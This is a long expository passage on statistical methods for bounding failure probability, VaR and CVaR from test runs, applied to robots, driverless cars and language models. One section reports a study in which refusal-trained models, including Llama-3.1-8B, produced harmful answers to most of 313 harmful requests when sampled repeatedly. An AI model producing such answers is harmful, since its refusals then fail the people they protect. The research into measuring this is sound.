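Every tail-risk bound is computed from the losses of $N$ runs drawn at random from the operational profile. A bound on the failure probability uses only whether each loss is above zero, while a bound on VaR uses the order of the losses. A bound on CVaR uses the sizes of the losses and an upper limit on the loss, which the assessor must know beforehand. The confidence below is 99% unless stated otherwise, so a method may give a false bound in at most one test in 100.

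### Tests without a failure

Suppose a regulator requires a failure probability of at most $p$, and a component completes $N$ independent runs without failing. A component that fails with probability exactly $p$ would do this with probability $(1-p)^N$, and a worse component would do it less often. If

$$(1-p)^N \le 0.01,$$

then any component that violates the requirement has at most a 1% chance of a clean record. For $p = 0.001$ this gives $N \ge \ln 0.01 / \ln 0.999 = 4602.9$, so the assessor needs 4,603 clean runs. For $p = 0.01$ the number is 459, and for $p = 0.0001$ it is 46,050. When $p$ is small, the number is close to $4.6/p$, so a target such as one in a billion would take billions of runs.

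The 99% is the test's minimum chance of rejecting a component that violates the requirement, not the probability that a component that passed meets it. If a supplier submits only components that violate the requirement, at most 1% of them will pass, but every one that passes will still violate it.

The rule uses only the score from each run, so it works even for components that nobody could analyse. *Verifiable Learned Behaviors via Motion Primitive Composition* (Benton, Solowjow and Akella, 2023) used it for robot behaviours that ChatGPT assembled from ready-made motions. In one task, a simulated robot had to search a grid of 100 cells with 30 obstacles for a goal, then travel back and forth between the goal and its starting cell. Each run scored 1 for success and −1 for failure.

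A test that allows no failures often rejects good components. A component with a failure probability of 0.0001, one tenth of the allowed 0.001, passes the 4,603-run test only 63% of the time.

### Tests with failures

The Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, also covers tests in which the component sometimes fails. If $k$ of the $N$ runs were failures, the bound is the largest failure probability that would still give $k$ or fewer failures at least 1% of the time:

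$$\bar p = \max\Big\{\, q : \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i} q^i (1-q)^{N-i} \ge 0.01 \Big\}.$$

The bound is false only when the test produces so few failures that, at the true failure probability, the chance of seeing that many or fewer was less than 1%. This happens in at most 1% of tests. When $k = 0$, the sum reduces to $(1-q)^N$ and the formula becomes the zero-failure rule.

If one run fails, the assessor needs 6,636 runs in total to support the claim that 4,603 clean runs would have supported. Two failures raise the total to about 8,400, and ten raise it to about 20,100. Longer tests that permit failures are fairer to suppliers of good components. For example, a component with a failure probability of 0.0001 has about a 95% chance of passing an 8,400-run test that permits two failures.

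The assessor has to fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose a component fails once in 4,603 runs, and the assessor then extends the test to 6,636 runs in the hope of seeing no more failures. The extension gives a component with a failure probability of 0.001 a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 1% to 1.6%, and further extensions raise it more.

Vincent and colleagues warn that most of the popular formulas do not guarantee the stated confidence. The simplest one adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed failure rate. If no failures occur in testing, both are zero, so the formula gives an upper bound of zero and certifies the component as perfect, even after only ten runs. Clopper-Pearson guarantees the stated confidence for every $N$, and they cite a proof that no method can improve on its one-sided form without adding randomness.

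### Value-at-risk from the largest loss

A single run has a loss below $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The chance that all $N$ losses fall below it is therefore at most $\alpha^N$:

$$P\Big(\max_i L_i < \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)\Big) \le \alpha^N .$$

The largest loss in a sample of $N$ runs is an upper bound on the VaR at level $\alpha$ with 99% confidence if $\alpha^N \le 0.01$. For the 99% VaR, this takes at least 459 runs. The number is the same for any component and any distribution of losses, so it applies to both a thermostat and a self-driving car.

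The zero-failure rule gave the same number for $p = 0.01$, because a 99% VaR of zero or less means a failure probability of at most 1%. The VaR bound also gives a margin, so if the largest loss in 459 encounters is −2, the assessor can certify that the car leaves at least 2 metres more than the required gap in 99% of encounters.

Component B, which overshoots by 20 metres in one encounter in 1,000, would show no failure in 63% of such tests. The assessor would then certify a 99% VaR of at most −2. This bound is correct, since B's true 99% VaR is −2, but the certificate would omit the 20-metre overshoot. In the other 37% of tests, the largest loss is 20, so the bound is 20, far above B's true VaR.

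Taking the largest loss as the bound also means that more testing makes the bound looser, because a longer test is more likely to include an extreme run. Akella and colleagues drew 5,000 values from a standard normal distribution, whose 99% VaR is about 2.33, and repeated this 30 times. The lowest of the 30 bounds was about 0.78 above the true VaR.

An assessor with more than 459 runs can get a tighter bound by using a smaller loss from the sample. The second-largest loss is a valid bound from 662 runs, and the third-largest from 838. With 10,000 runs, the assessor can skip more than 70 of the largest losses. Component B would fail about ten times in that many runs, so the bound would almost certainly be −2, its true VaR. Vincent and colleagues recommend this version. They say that statisticians have known it since 1945, but that many people who now bound VaR from samples seem unaware of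 it and use weaker formulas.

### The scenario approach and conformal prediction

Akella and colleagues derived the largest-loss bound from the scenario approach, a technique for choosing a design when its requirements are uncertain. A design that meets every possible requirement is usually too hard to find, so engineers draw $N$ requirements at random and find the best design that meets those. Here the design is a single number $\zeta$, and each run requires that $\zeta$ be at least as large as its loss. The best $\zeta$ is the smallest one that meets all $N$ requirements, which is the largest loss in the sample.

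Campi and Garatti proved in 2008 how well such a design copes with requirements outside the sample. Let $V$ be the probability that a new random requirement rules out the chosen design. If the problem is convex and the engineers adjust $r$ numbers, then

$$P(V > \varepsilon) \le \sum_{i=0}^{r-1} \binom{N}{i} \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

With $r = 1$ the right-hand side is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, as before. In general it is the sum from the Clopper-Pearson bound with $r-1$ failures, so each extra number the assessor fits requires as many additional runs as permitting one more failure. Suppose an assessor wants the smallest circle on the road that contains all the places where the car stopped in the test. The circle has three adjustable numbers, two for its centre and one for its radius, so the assessor needs 838 runs to claim that the car will stop inside it 99% of the time.

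Conformal prediction, a family of methods that put error margins around any model's predictions, reaches a similar result with fewer runs. If the $N$ test losses and the next loss are exchangeable, the next loss is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ places in the ranking, so it exceeds all the others with probability at most $1/(N+1)$. After 99 runs, the next loss has at least a 99% chance of being no larger than the largest so far.

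This method needs 99 runs instead of 459 because its 99% is an average over all the tests the assessor might have run. When losses vary continuously, the largest of 99 losses falls below the 99% VaR in 37% of tests, and more than 1% of later runs will then exceed that limit. Other tests give a limit that is higher than necessary, which keeps the average at 99%. A regulator who approves 100,000 cars based on one test needs a bound that holds for that test with a stated confidence. Vincent and colleagues obtain such a bound by adapting mathematical tools from conformal prediction.

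### CVaR and the ceiling on the loss

Samples alone give no upper bound on CVaR, because a failure too rare to appear in the test can raise the CVaR by any amount if its loss is large enough. VaR avoids this problem because it does not depend on how large the worst losses are.

The assessor must therefore bring in knowledge from outside the test. One option is to assume the loss is sub-Gaussian, meaning roughly that extreme losses are at least as rare as under a bell curve of known width. The test can't confirm this assumption, because the assumption concerns losses larger than any in the sample. The other option is to use a ceiling $U$ that no loss can exceed. Vincent and colleagues suggest finding a ceiling for each time step of a run and multiplying it by the number of steps. For the braking component, we assume a ceiling of 30 metres.

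The standard bound uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. Let $F_N(z)$ be the share of test losses at or below $z$, and $F(z)$ the true share. With 99% confidence, $F(z)$ is at least $F_N(z) - \varepsilon$ for every $z$ at once, where

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{2N}} .$$

The assessor must therefore allow for a share $\varepsilon$ of runs that looked harmless in the test but could end at the ceiling, $U$. To compute the bound, the assessor moves this share of the sample from the smallest losses to $U$ and calculates the CVaR of the altered sample. The 99% CVaR averages the worst 1% of runs, so if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 or more, the moved runs fill that whole 1% and the bound equals the ceiling, which the assessor knew before the test. The bound falls below the ceiling only when $\varepsilon$ is less than 0.01, which takes more than $\ln 100 / (2 \times 0.01^2)$, or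 about 23,000, runs.

Much tighter bounds exist, because the DKW inequality allows the same error at every point of the distribution, although a sample pins down the shares of rare outcomes more precisely than those of common ones. In *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, Akella and colleagues use only the largest loss $M_N$ and the ceiling. With 99% confidence, at most a share $\eta = 1 - 0.01^{1/N}$ of runs exceeds $M_N$. Counting these runs at the ceiling and the rest of the worst 1% at $M_N$ gives

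$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.99}(L) \le M_N + \frac{\eta}{0.01}\,(U - M_N).$$

This improves on the ceiling from 459 runs onwards, but it can never be lower than the largest loss in the test.

An assessor can also combine the CVaR formula with Clopper-Pearson. The assessor chooses a loss threshold before the test, say −2, and afterwards computes the Clopper-Pearson upper bound $\bar p$ on the share of runs with a larger loss. If the assessor counts all of those runs at the ceiling, the CVaR formula with $z = -2$ gives an upper bound of $-2 + 32\,\bar p / 0.01$.

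The table compares the three bounds for component B, whose true 99% CVaR is 0.2, when exactly one run in 1,000 fails in the test.

| Runs | DKW | Largest loss | Failure count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 20.5 | 4.4 |
| 100,000 | 15.6 | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1 | 20.0 | 1.4 |

Counting failures works well here because B has no losses between −2 and 20. It would do worse for a component whose losses are more spread out. Even for B, the bound it gives never falls below 1.2, because it treats every 20-metre overshoot as a 30-metre one. The DKW bound does approach the true value, but slowly. Component A's true CVaR is −1.7, which would pass a limit of zero, but its DKW bound would reach zero only after about 8.2 million runs.

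Which bound is tighter depends on the risk level. At a 70% risk level and 80% confidence, the DKW bound is lower than the ceiling on the loss once there are at least nine runs. With 100 runs at the same levels, Vincent and colleagues found that the DKW bound was closer to the true CVaR than the bound from the largest observed loss.

### Tests on simulated robots

Experiments test whether these bounds hold as often as they should in theory. Akella and colleagues simulated the Robotarium, a remotely accessible laboratory of small wheeled robots. Three robots started from random positions, and each had to come within 10 centimetres of its own random goal within 30 seconds while staying at least 15 centimetres from the others. Akella and colleagues wanted a bound that would hold for at least 97.25% of runs, with a one-in-a-million chance of error. This requires 496 runs, and they used 500.

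The largest loss, which serves as the limit, was −0.0103, so every run succeeded. In 20,000 further runs, 0.13% had a loss above that limit, well below the permitted 2.75%. When the 500-run test was repeated 50 times, all 50 limits held, and none was exceeded by more than 1.14% of runs. But the limits varied a lot. At least one reached 2.26, which means its 500 runs included a failure, so the same robots could pass or fail a requirement of zero loss depending on the sample.

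Akella and colleagues also tested six robots instead of three, which doubled the number of positions and headings that vary between runs. They still used 500 runs per test, and all 50 limits held again, with at most 1.46% of runs above any of them. This agrees with the theorem, whose bound does not depend on the number of variables. The repeats can't confirm the error rate of one in a million, because by the zero-failure rule, 50 successes out of 50 show only that the rate is below about 9%. The one-in-a-million figure rests on the proof. The 2.75% is also a share of uniformly drawn starting positions and goals, which may not match how often each would occur in use.

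Vincent and colleagues chose a confidence of only 80%, which makes errors frequent enough to count. They used three simulated bodies common in tests of learning methods: the Ant, the Half Cheetah and the Swimmer. Only each body's starting state was random. For each measure they took one fixed sequence of control commands, estimated the true value from 10,000 runs, then computed the bound 1,000 times, each time from 100 new runs. All the bounds held at least 80% of the time. Those on VaR and failure probability were close to the true values, while those on the mean and CVaR were somewhat loose.

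In another experiment, a simulated robot hand had to turn an egg whose weight and friction were uncertain. Vincent and colleagues prepared 20 plans, ran each one 30 times, computed a bound on the 70% VaR of each, and picked the plan with the lowest bound. Over 500 repetitions, the chosen plan's bound held less often than the guaranteed 80%, because the lowest of 20 bounds is likely to belong to a plan whose test runs went unusually well by chance.

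In the worst case, all the plans are equally good, and the winner's bound is true only if all 20 bounds are. At 99% confidence for each, that has a probability of $0.99^{20}$, or 82%. To keep the overall error at $\delta$ when choosing among $m$ candidates, each bound may be wrong with a probability of at most

$$1 - (1-\delta)^{1/m}.$$

With 20 candidates and $\delta = 0.01$, the corrected $\delta$ for each candidate is about 0.0005, so the assessor needs 756 runs per candidate, instead of 459, to bound the 99% VaR. With the correction, the winning plan's bound held at least as often as guaranteed. Vincent and colleagues note that earlier work, including *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, chose controllers by their bounds without this correction.

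### Certifying the output of language models

Conformal risk control limits an average loss by letting a component decline to answer. Kotte (2026) studied it in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* for language models on tasks with checkable answers, such as finding names in a text or answering factual questions. The loss ranges from 0 for a perfect answer to 1 for a complete miss. The system withholds any answer whose reliability score falls below a threshold. The procedure uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the average loss of released answers below a target $t$, with 90% confidence in this study. If every answer is either right or wrong, this average is the probability that a released answer is wrong.

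Kotte proves that some targets are impossible to meet without withholding many answers. Let $\mu$ be the average loss if the model answers everything, $M$ the largest possible loss, and $a$ the share of answers withheld. The released answers have an average loss of at most $t$ and the withheld ones at most $M$, so

$$\mu \le (1-a)\,t + a\,M, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad a \ge \frac{\mu - t}{M - t}.$$

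On CoNLL-2003, a standard test of finding names in text, a model with 72 billion weights had an average loss of 0.24. To meet a target of 0.10, any method must withhold at least 0.14/0.9, or 15.6%, of its answers. A model with 3 billion weights had an average loss of 0.42, which raises the minimum to 35.6%. More calibration data or a tighter inequality cannot lower this minimum, because it follows arithmetically from the average loss and the target. Reaching the minimum requires a score that reliably separates bad answers from good ones. If the score carries no information, withholding some answers does not improve the rest.

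The study compares three ways of deciding whether a threshold is safe. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin to the average loss on the examples, and that margin depends only on the number of examples. A Bernstein inequality also accounts for how much the losses vary, so its margin is smaller when they vary little. The third method is a betting game in which a stake starts at 1 and grows whenever an answer's loss is below the target. If the true average loss is at or above the target, the stake does not grow on average, so it reaches 10 with probability at most 10%. A stake of 10 is therefore evidence, at 90% confidence, that the threshold is safe.

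Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with six models and targets up to 0.20. He certified 51 combinations with Hoeffding's inequality, 72 with Bernstein's and 80 with the betting method. None of these certificates failed on the held-out test data. Across five random splits of the data, one of the 409 certificates from the betting method failed, a rate far below the permitted 10%.

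The choice of method mattered less than how easy the task was. Of the 80 combinations that the betting method certified, 72 came from a group of 88 in which the loss hardly varied. It certified eight of the other 628. The best method certified 28% of the name-finding combinations and 13% of the question-answering ones at a target of 0.40, but few customers would call an average loss of 0.40 safe. These counts come from one researcher's benchmark and could differ for newer models, but the floor holds for any model.

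Withholding an answer helps only if something safer can take over. A person can read the documents that a name-finding model skips, but a car cannot go without an output from its braking network when a pedestrian is 10 metres ahead, unless a backup takes over. If the network fails in 1% of encounters and the limit is 0.1%, it must hand over at least 0.9% of encounters to another system that can handle them.

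### Conditions for a valid bound

All these bounds require runs from the operational profile, and most require the runs to be independent. Suppose an assessor records nine encounters a day for 51 days, 459 in all, and each day's weather determines whether all nine succeed or fail. The test then contains only 51 independent results, so a record with no failures supports a failure probability of at most 1% with 40% confidence instead of 99%. Vincent and colleagues avoid a similar problem within runs by treating each complete run, rather than each moment, as one sample. Simulated samples can also depend on one another. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* draws possible versions of a system with a method whose successive draws resemble each other. It proposes either keeping only widely spaced draws or restarting the method for each draw. Exchangeable runs are enough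 for the conformal guarantee about the next loss, but not in general for a bound that holds with 99% confidence for a particular test.

The component must also stay the same during the test and afterwards. It may behave randomly, as long as the rule behind the randomness is fixed. A component that keeps learning during the test changes slightly from run to run, so no single version is tested in all 4,603 runs.

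After a redesign, the assessor needs new runs, because encounters that guided the repair are no longer an independent test. Even then, repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck. If a supplier submits 20 versions that all just miss the requirement, and each is tested on new runs at 99% confidence, there is an 18% chance that at least one passes. The correction for choosing among 20 plans also applies here, provided the supplier reports every attempt.

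Finally, the bound depends on correctly judging whether each run failed. If the program that checks the runs misses half of all failures, 4,603 apparently clean runs support a bound of 0.002 on the failure probability, not 0.001. Counting a success as a failure is less harmful because it makes the bound more cautious. For example, Kotte's question-answering tasks count an answer as wrong unless it matches the reference exactly, so a correct answer in different words raises the measured loss. The check that Benton and colleagues use can miss failures. It counts a run as a success if the behaviour finishes and each motion ends where it should, so a language model that misunderstood the request could assemble a behaviour that passes in every run without doing what the user wanted.

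## How far into the tail testing can reach

A test of 4,603 runs without a failure supports a failure probability of one in 1,000, but the strictest requirements in aviation are about a million times lower. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a program against a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour flight. A program that just meets this limit runs for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures, so testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

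These are average waiting times for a single failure, and one failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate. To claim with 99% confidence that the rate is within the limit, the testers need about 4.6 × 10¹⁰ hours without any failure, or 525 years on 10,000 copies. A car maker with a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would need 126 years, and the public would be using the component throughout.

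### Slow systems and fast simulators

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that handle few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. Let $K$ be the number of inputs per hour, $t$ the length of a mission in hours, $R$ the time it takes to test one input, and $P$ the permitted failure probability per mission. The expected time until a program that just meets the limit fails in testing is

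$$D \approx \frac{R\,K\,t}{P}.$$

A flight control program with 10 inputs per second handles 360,000 inputs in 10 hours, so the allowed failure probability per input is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A program with one input per hour handles 10 in the same period, so its allowed probability is 10⁻¹⁰ per input. If every test takes 0.1 seconds, the expected testing time is 1.14 million years for the first program and 31.7 years for the second. It falls to 1.32 years at one input per day and 16 days at one per month.

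Butler and Finelli doubt that this often helps. Engineers cannot slow down a flight control program to make it easier to test, and slow systems usually do more computing per input, so $R$ rises as $K$ falls. Someone also has to decide whether each output was right, which may take longer than producing it.

The braking component belongs partly to each kind. Suppose a car meets one emergency per 1,000 hours of driving. A limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour then allows one failure in a million emergencies, and supporting that claim takes 4.6 million simulated emergencies without a failure. At one run per second, this would take 53 days on one simulator, or little more than an hour on a thousand. But the network also processes many images per second between emergencies, and it might brake hard for a shadow on an empty motorway. The arithmetic for fast systems applies to these failures.

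Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that even all the other evidence they examined besides testing, such as good engineering practice and redundant design, often fell several orders of magnitude short when combined. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They think the main doubt now concerns the test harness, which feeds inputs to the program, and the test oracle, which judges its outputs. If there is a 1% chance that the oracle overlooks a whole class of failures, a billion more runs with the same oracle leave that chance at 1%.

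Requirements had become stricter in the meantime. The protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 10 million. For a later reactor design proposed in Britain, the limit was one in a billion.

### Extrapolating from repairs

A test that ends in failure is still useful because engineers can repair the fault and continue. Reliability growth models predict the latest version's failure rate from the record of these repairs. Butler and Finelli fitted one such model to data from an experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth, and its logarithm fell roughly along a straight line.

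If the line continued, the program would reach 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ after 23 repairs. Each fault is rarer than the one before, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at 10 inputs per second. If a program received only one input per minute, testers could run it a thousand times faster than real time, but finding the last fault that needed repair would still take 42 years. The model saves little time, even if its straight line holds far beyond the data.

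In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied several growth models to a newer record of this kind, from Waymo's driverless cars. It covered 51 months and 528 disengagements, events in which a human driver took over from the car. After correcting each model for its past errors, they estimated that the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They recommend using such forecasts to plan tests but not to judge safety, because the latest software update may have broken the trend, and the model would not reflect this until the next failure.

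### Miles on the road

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the best-known calculation for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. To claim with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

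The same rule gives the claim that any fatality-free distance supports:

| Miles without a fatality | Upper bound per 100 million miles (95% confidence) | Compared with human drivers in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 15 | 14 times as high |
| 100 million | 3.0 | 2.7 times as high |
| 275 million | 1.09 | equal |
| 1 billion | 0.30 | about a quarter |
| 27.5 billion | 0.011 | one hundredth |

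*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020 and that its yearly mileage was rising. Even without a single death, that mileage could not rule out a fatality rate 14 times that of human drivers. A few hundred million miles can test whether a fleet is about as safe as human drivers, but cannot show that it is a hundred times safer.

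One fatality raises the requirement from 275 million miles to 435 million. If driverless cars have a fatality rate 20% below the human one, it takes about 5 billion miles, and some 43 fatal accidents, to establish with 95% confidence that they are safer than human drivers. The company will also have changed the software many times by then, so most of those miles will have been driven by versions no longer on the road.

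More frequent events are easier to measure. Supporting a limit of one crash per 10 million miles takes only 30 million crash-free miles. But a low rate of minor crashes does not establish a low rate of fatal ones, because fatal crashes may have different causes.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

Before a road test, the car's developers have already run simulations, and they may have added a simple safety system that can stop the car without using machine learning. Bayesian inference lets an assessor take this evidence into account. The assessor states a prior distribution, which says how probable each failure rate is before the test, and updates it with the test results. This gives the probability that the car meets the limit, which a classical confidence level does not provide.

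The prior is hard to state. An assessor may be able to defend a single statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below this target", but not a complete curve, and when the test produces few or no failures, the shape of the curve strongly affects the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues extended to driverless cars, uses only the single statement. Its result is the lowest final probability given by any prior consistent with that statement.

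Let $X$ be the unknown chance of a fatality per mile, $\varepsilon$ the developers' target, and $\theta$ the assessor's prior probability that $X \le \varepsilon$. The claim to support is $X \le p$, where $p$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. If the test has no fatalities, the worst prior places probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$, the least favourable rate that still meets the target. It places the rest just above $p$, where an unsafe car is hardest to detect. After $n$ miles,

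$$P(X \le p) \ge \frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Setting this equal to the required probability $c$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{(1-\theta)\,c}{\theta\,(1-c)}.$$

Zhao and colleagues set $p$ to the human rate, $\varepsilon$ to a hundredth of it and $c$ to 95%. With $\theta = 0.9$, the company needs 69 million fatality-free miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With $\theta = 0.1$, it needs 476 million. The two methods give the same figure when $\theta$ is about 0.49. At $\theta = 0.95$, the formula gives zero miles because the assessor is already as confident as the regulator requires.

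The strong prior requires the assessor to believe, with 90% probability, that the cars are already a hundred times safer than human drivers. Supporting that rate by road testing alone, at 90% confidence, would take 21 billion fatality-free miles. The method can never support a limit below $\varepsilon$, however long the test, because the assessor has said nothing about rates below that target.

With $\theta = 0.9$, a single fatality raises the requirement for matching human drivers from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because the prior also includes the lowest fatality rate that any car could achieve, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile to allow for events such as a burst tyre. Once someone has died, under the worst-case prior, a car that meets its target has this lowest rate. A fatality is then almost impossible in a good car, so it counts heavily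 as evidence of a bad one. Raising the lowest rate to 10⁻¹³ reduces the requirement to about 1.1 billion miles, so the result can shift by hundreds of millions of miles because of a figure that nobody can measure well.

In their longer 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing $\theta$ on the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that later turned out to be free of safety faults. They also extend the method to new software versions and new environments, where the assessor states how the failure rates before and after the change are related. A new kind of learned component has little history to use, and Zhao and colleagues consider justifying priors strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars an unsolved problem.

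### Sampling where failures are likely

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing dangerous encounters more often than they occur. It then corrects for the excess. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of encounter $x$ under the operational profile and $Q(x)$ its probability in the test. The estimate of the failure probability from $N$ runs is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[L(x_i) > 0],$$

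where the last factor is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. An encounter that the test makes a thousand times too frequent counts for a thousandth as much.

Suppose that one encounter in 100,000 involves a pedestrian on an icy road, and that the braking component fails in 40% of these and nowhere else. Its failure probability is 4 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter, so a million ordinary encounters would produce about four failures. If the assessor makes half of 1,000 simulated encounters icy, the component will fail in about 200. Each failure is given a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002 to correct for the oversampling, and the estimate is 200 × 0.00002 / 1,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁶, with a typical error of about 6%.

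Now suppose the component also fails whenever the sun is low behind the pedestrian, which happens in one encounter in 10,000. The assessor did not suspect this, and the test includes such an encounter only once in a million runs. The true failure probability is 1.04 × 10⁻⁴, but 999 out of 1,000 such tests contain no low sun and still give an estimate of about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is 26 times too low. The rare test that does include it gives an estimate of about 0.1. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the true probability over all possible tests, but nearly every individual estimate is badly wrong. The usual error bars don't reveal the error, because they depend on the failures that the test found.

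*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) states that the formula requires the test distribution to give some probability to every outcome that can occur in use. An assessor can meet this condition by drawing some of the runs from the original distribution. In the braking example, drawing half of the 1,000 runs from the operational profile gives the test a 5% chance of including low sun, so the assessor would still usually miss it.

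Every choice of $Q$ has this problem when the component is a black box. The probabilities in $P$ and in $Q$ both add up to one, so a test that makes some encounters more frequent must make others less frequent, and failures among those others become harder to find than in ordinary random testing. Importance sampling can therefore produce a good estimate from few runs if the assessor knows where the failures are. Without that knowledge, it cannot replace the clean runs that an upper bound needs.

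Angell and colleagues used the method to estimate how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a given request. Because the model draws its answers at random, it can refuse a request thousands of times before giving a harmful answer. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. One of these, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely reply. When they drew 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

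To reduce the number of replies needed, the researchers sampled from altered versions of each model that give harmful answers more often, then reweighted the results. With 10 to 20 times fewer replies, their estimates mostly matched those from ordinary sampling. They could estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary replies, which would contain one harmful answer on average at that probability, so the experiment cannot confirm much lower estimates. The method also requires a way to alter the model and the exact probability of each reply under the original and altered models. An assessor with only black-box access has neither.

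Small changes in wording that are not meant to deceive the model could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate figure for one request is a poor guide to the figure for another.

Multilevel splitting is another way to simulate rare events. It divides the path to failure into stages, for instance stopping with less than 1 metre to spare beyond the required gap, then less than half a metre, then closer than the required gap. The simulator copies the runs that reach each stage and continues the copies from there. If there are six stages and one run in 10 passes each, a few thousand runs give an estimate of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Like a guided search, this works only if the loss rises on the way to failure, so it would not help with components A and B.

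Both methods produce failures on purpose. This is harmless in a driving simulator, but Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) warn in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that it may be dangerous for AI systems whose failures are severe even during evaluation.

### Fitting a bell curve

Another approach is to measure how close each run came to failing and extrapolate from the near misses. The Robustness Measurement and Assessment method (RoMA) does this for networks that classify inputs. It makes many copies of one input, such as a picture of a pedestrian, each with slight random changes, and records the highest score the network gives to any wrong class for each copy. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and tries to transform them to fit one if they do not. From the fitted curve, it calculates how often the highest wrong-class score would exceed a chosen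 threshold.

An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many inputs of one class and averages the results. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes it as the basis for certificates under AI regulation and cites a comparison with an exact method on the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks. RoMA's probabilities were within 1% of the exact ones and took less than 16 minutes to compute, while the exact method took hours.

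That is good agreement for failure probabilities of several per cent, but it doesn't show that the method is accurate for very small ones. In a similar comparison on text with typing errors, RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44% when the exact value was 94.61%, a difference of 0.17 percentage points. A method with errors of that size cannot distinguish a failure probability of one in 1,000 from one in a billion.

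For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, the threshold must lie about six standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 1,000 scores from a normal distribution is usually a little over three standard deviations above the mean, so the test of normality cannot check the second half of that distance. If one altered picture in 100,000 triggers an unrelated fault, 1,000 samples have a 99% chance of missing it, and the fitted curve would still give 10⁻⁹, which is 10,000 times too low. Even if the scores are exactly normal, an estimate of the standard deviation from 1,000 samples is typically off by about 2%, which at six standard deviations is enough to double the estimated failure probability.

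Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee is lost when the scores are not normally distributed, which is common for language models reading text with typos, and that random samples may miss a narrow region of catastrophic failures. They suggest narrowing the certified conditions until the scores pass the normality test. This restores the calculation but leaves the excluded conditions without a certificate.

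### A target of 10⁻⁹ for automatic braking

Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with a network that detects pedestrians for automatic emergency braking. They adopt the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and divide it among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, according to how often each occurs. The developer runs gRoMA on a sample of images and adds an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The network passes if the resulting upper bound is at most 10⁻⁹.

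They say that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the necessary number of samples in advance, but they do not give the number. For an error margin of $\tau$ and 99% confidence, it is

$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2\tau^2}.$$

The margin cannot exceed the limit itself, so $\tau$ is at most 10⁻⁹ and $n$ is at least 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a million images per second would need about 73,000 years. The zero-failure rule would take 4.6 × 10⁹ images, which the same computer could check in 77 minutes if anyone could collect and label them. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more images because its margin doesn't depend on how rare the failures are. Levy and Perl call the inequality "notoriously conservative" and say this risks rejecting good networks, but at this target no network could pass.

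The limit is also harder to interpret because it applies to an hour of driving, while gRoMA estimates the probability that an altered image causes an error. At 10 images per second, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image if every error counts as a failure. gRoMA also starts from images that the network has classified correctly, so its estimate excludes pedestrians the network misses in clear, unaltered images.

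Levy and Perl describe the example as a proof of concept. They report no measurements from a braking system and list tests on a real one as future work. The example shows how a regulator might lay out such a certificate, but not that anyone can reach 10⁻⁹ with this method.

### Forecasting the worst request

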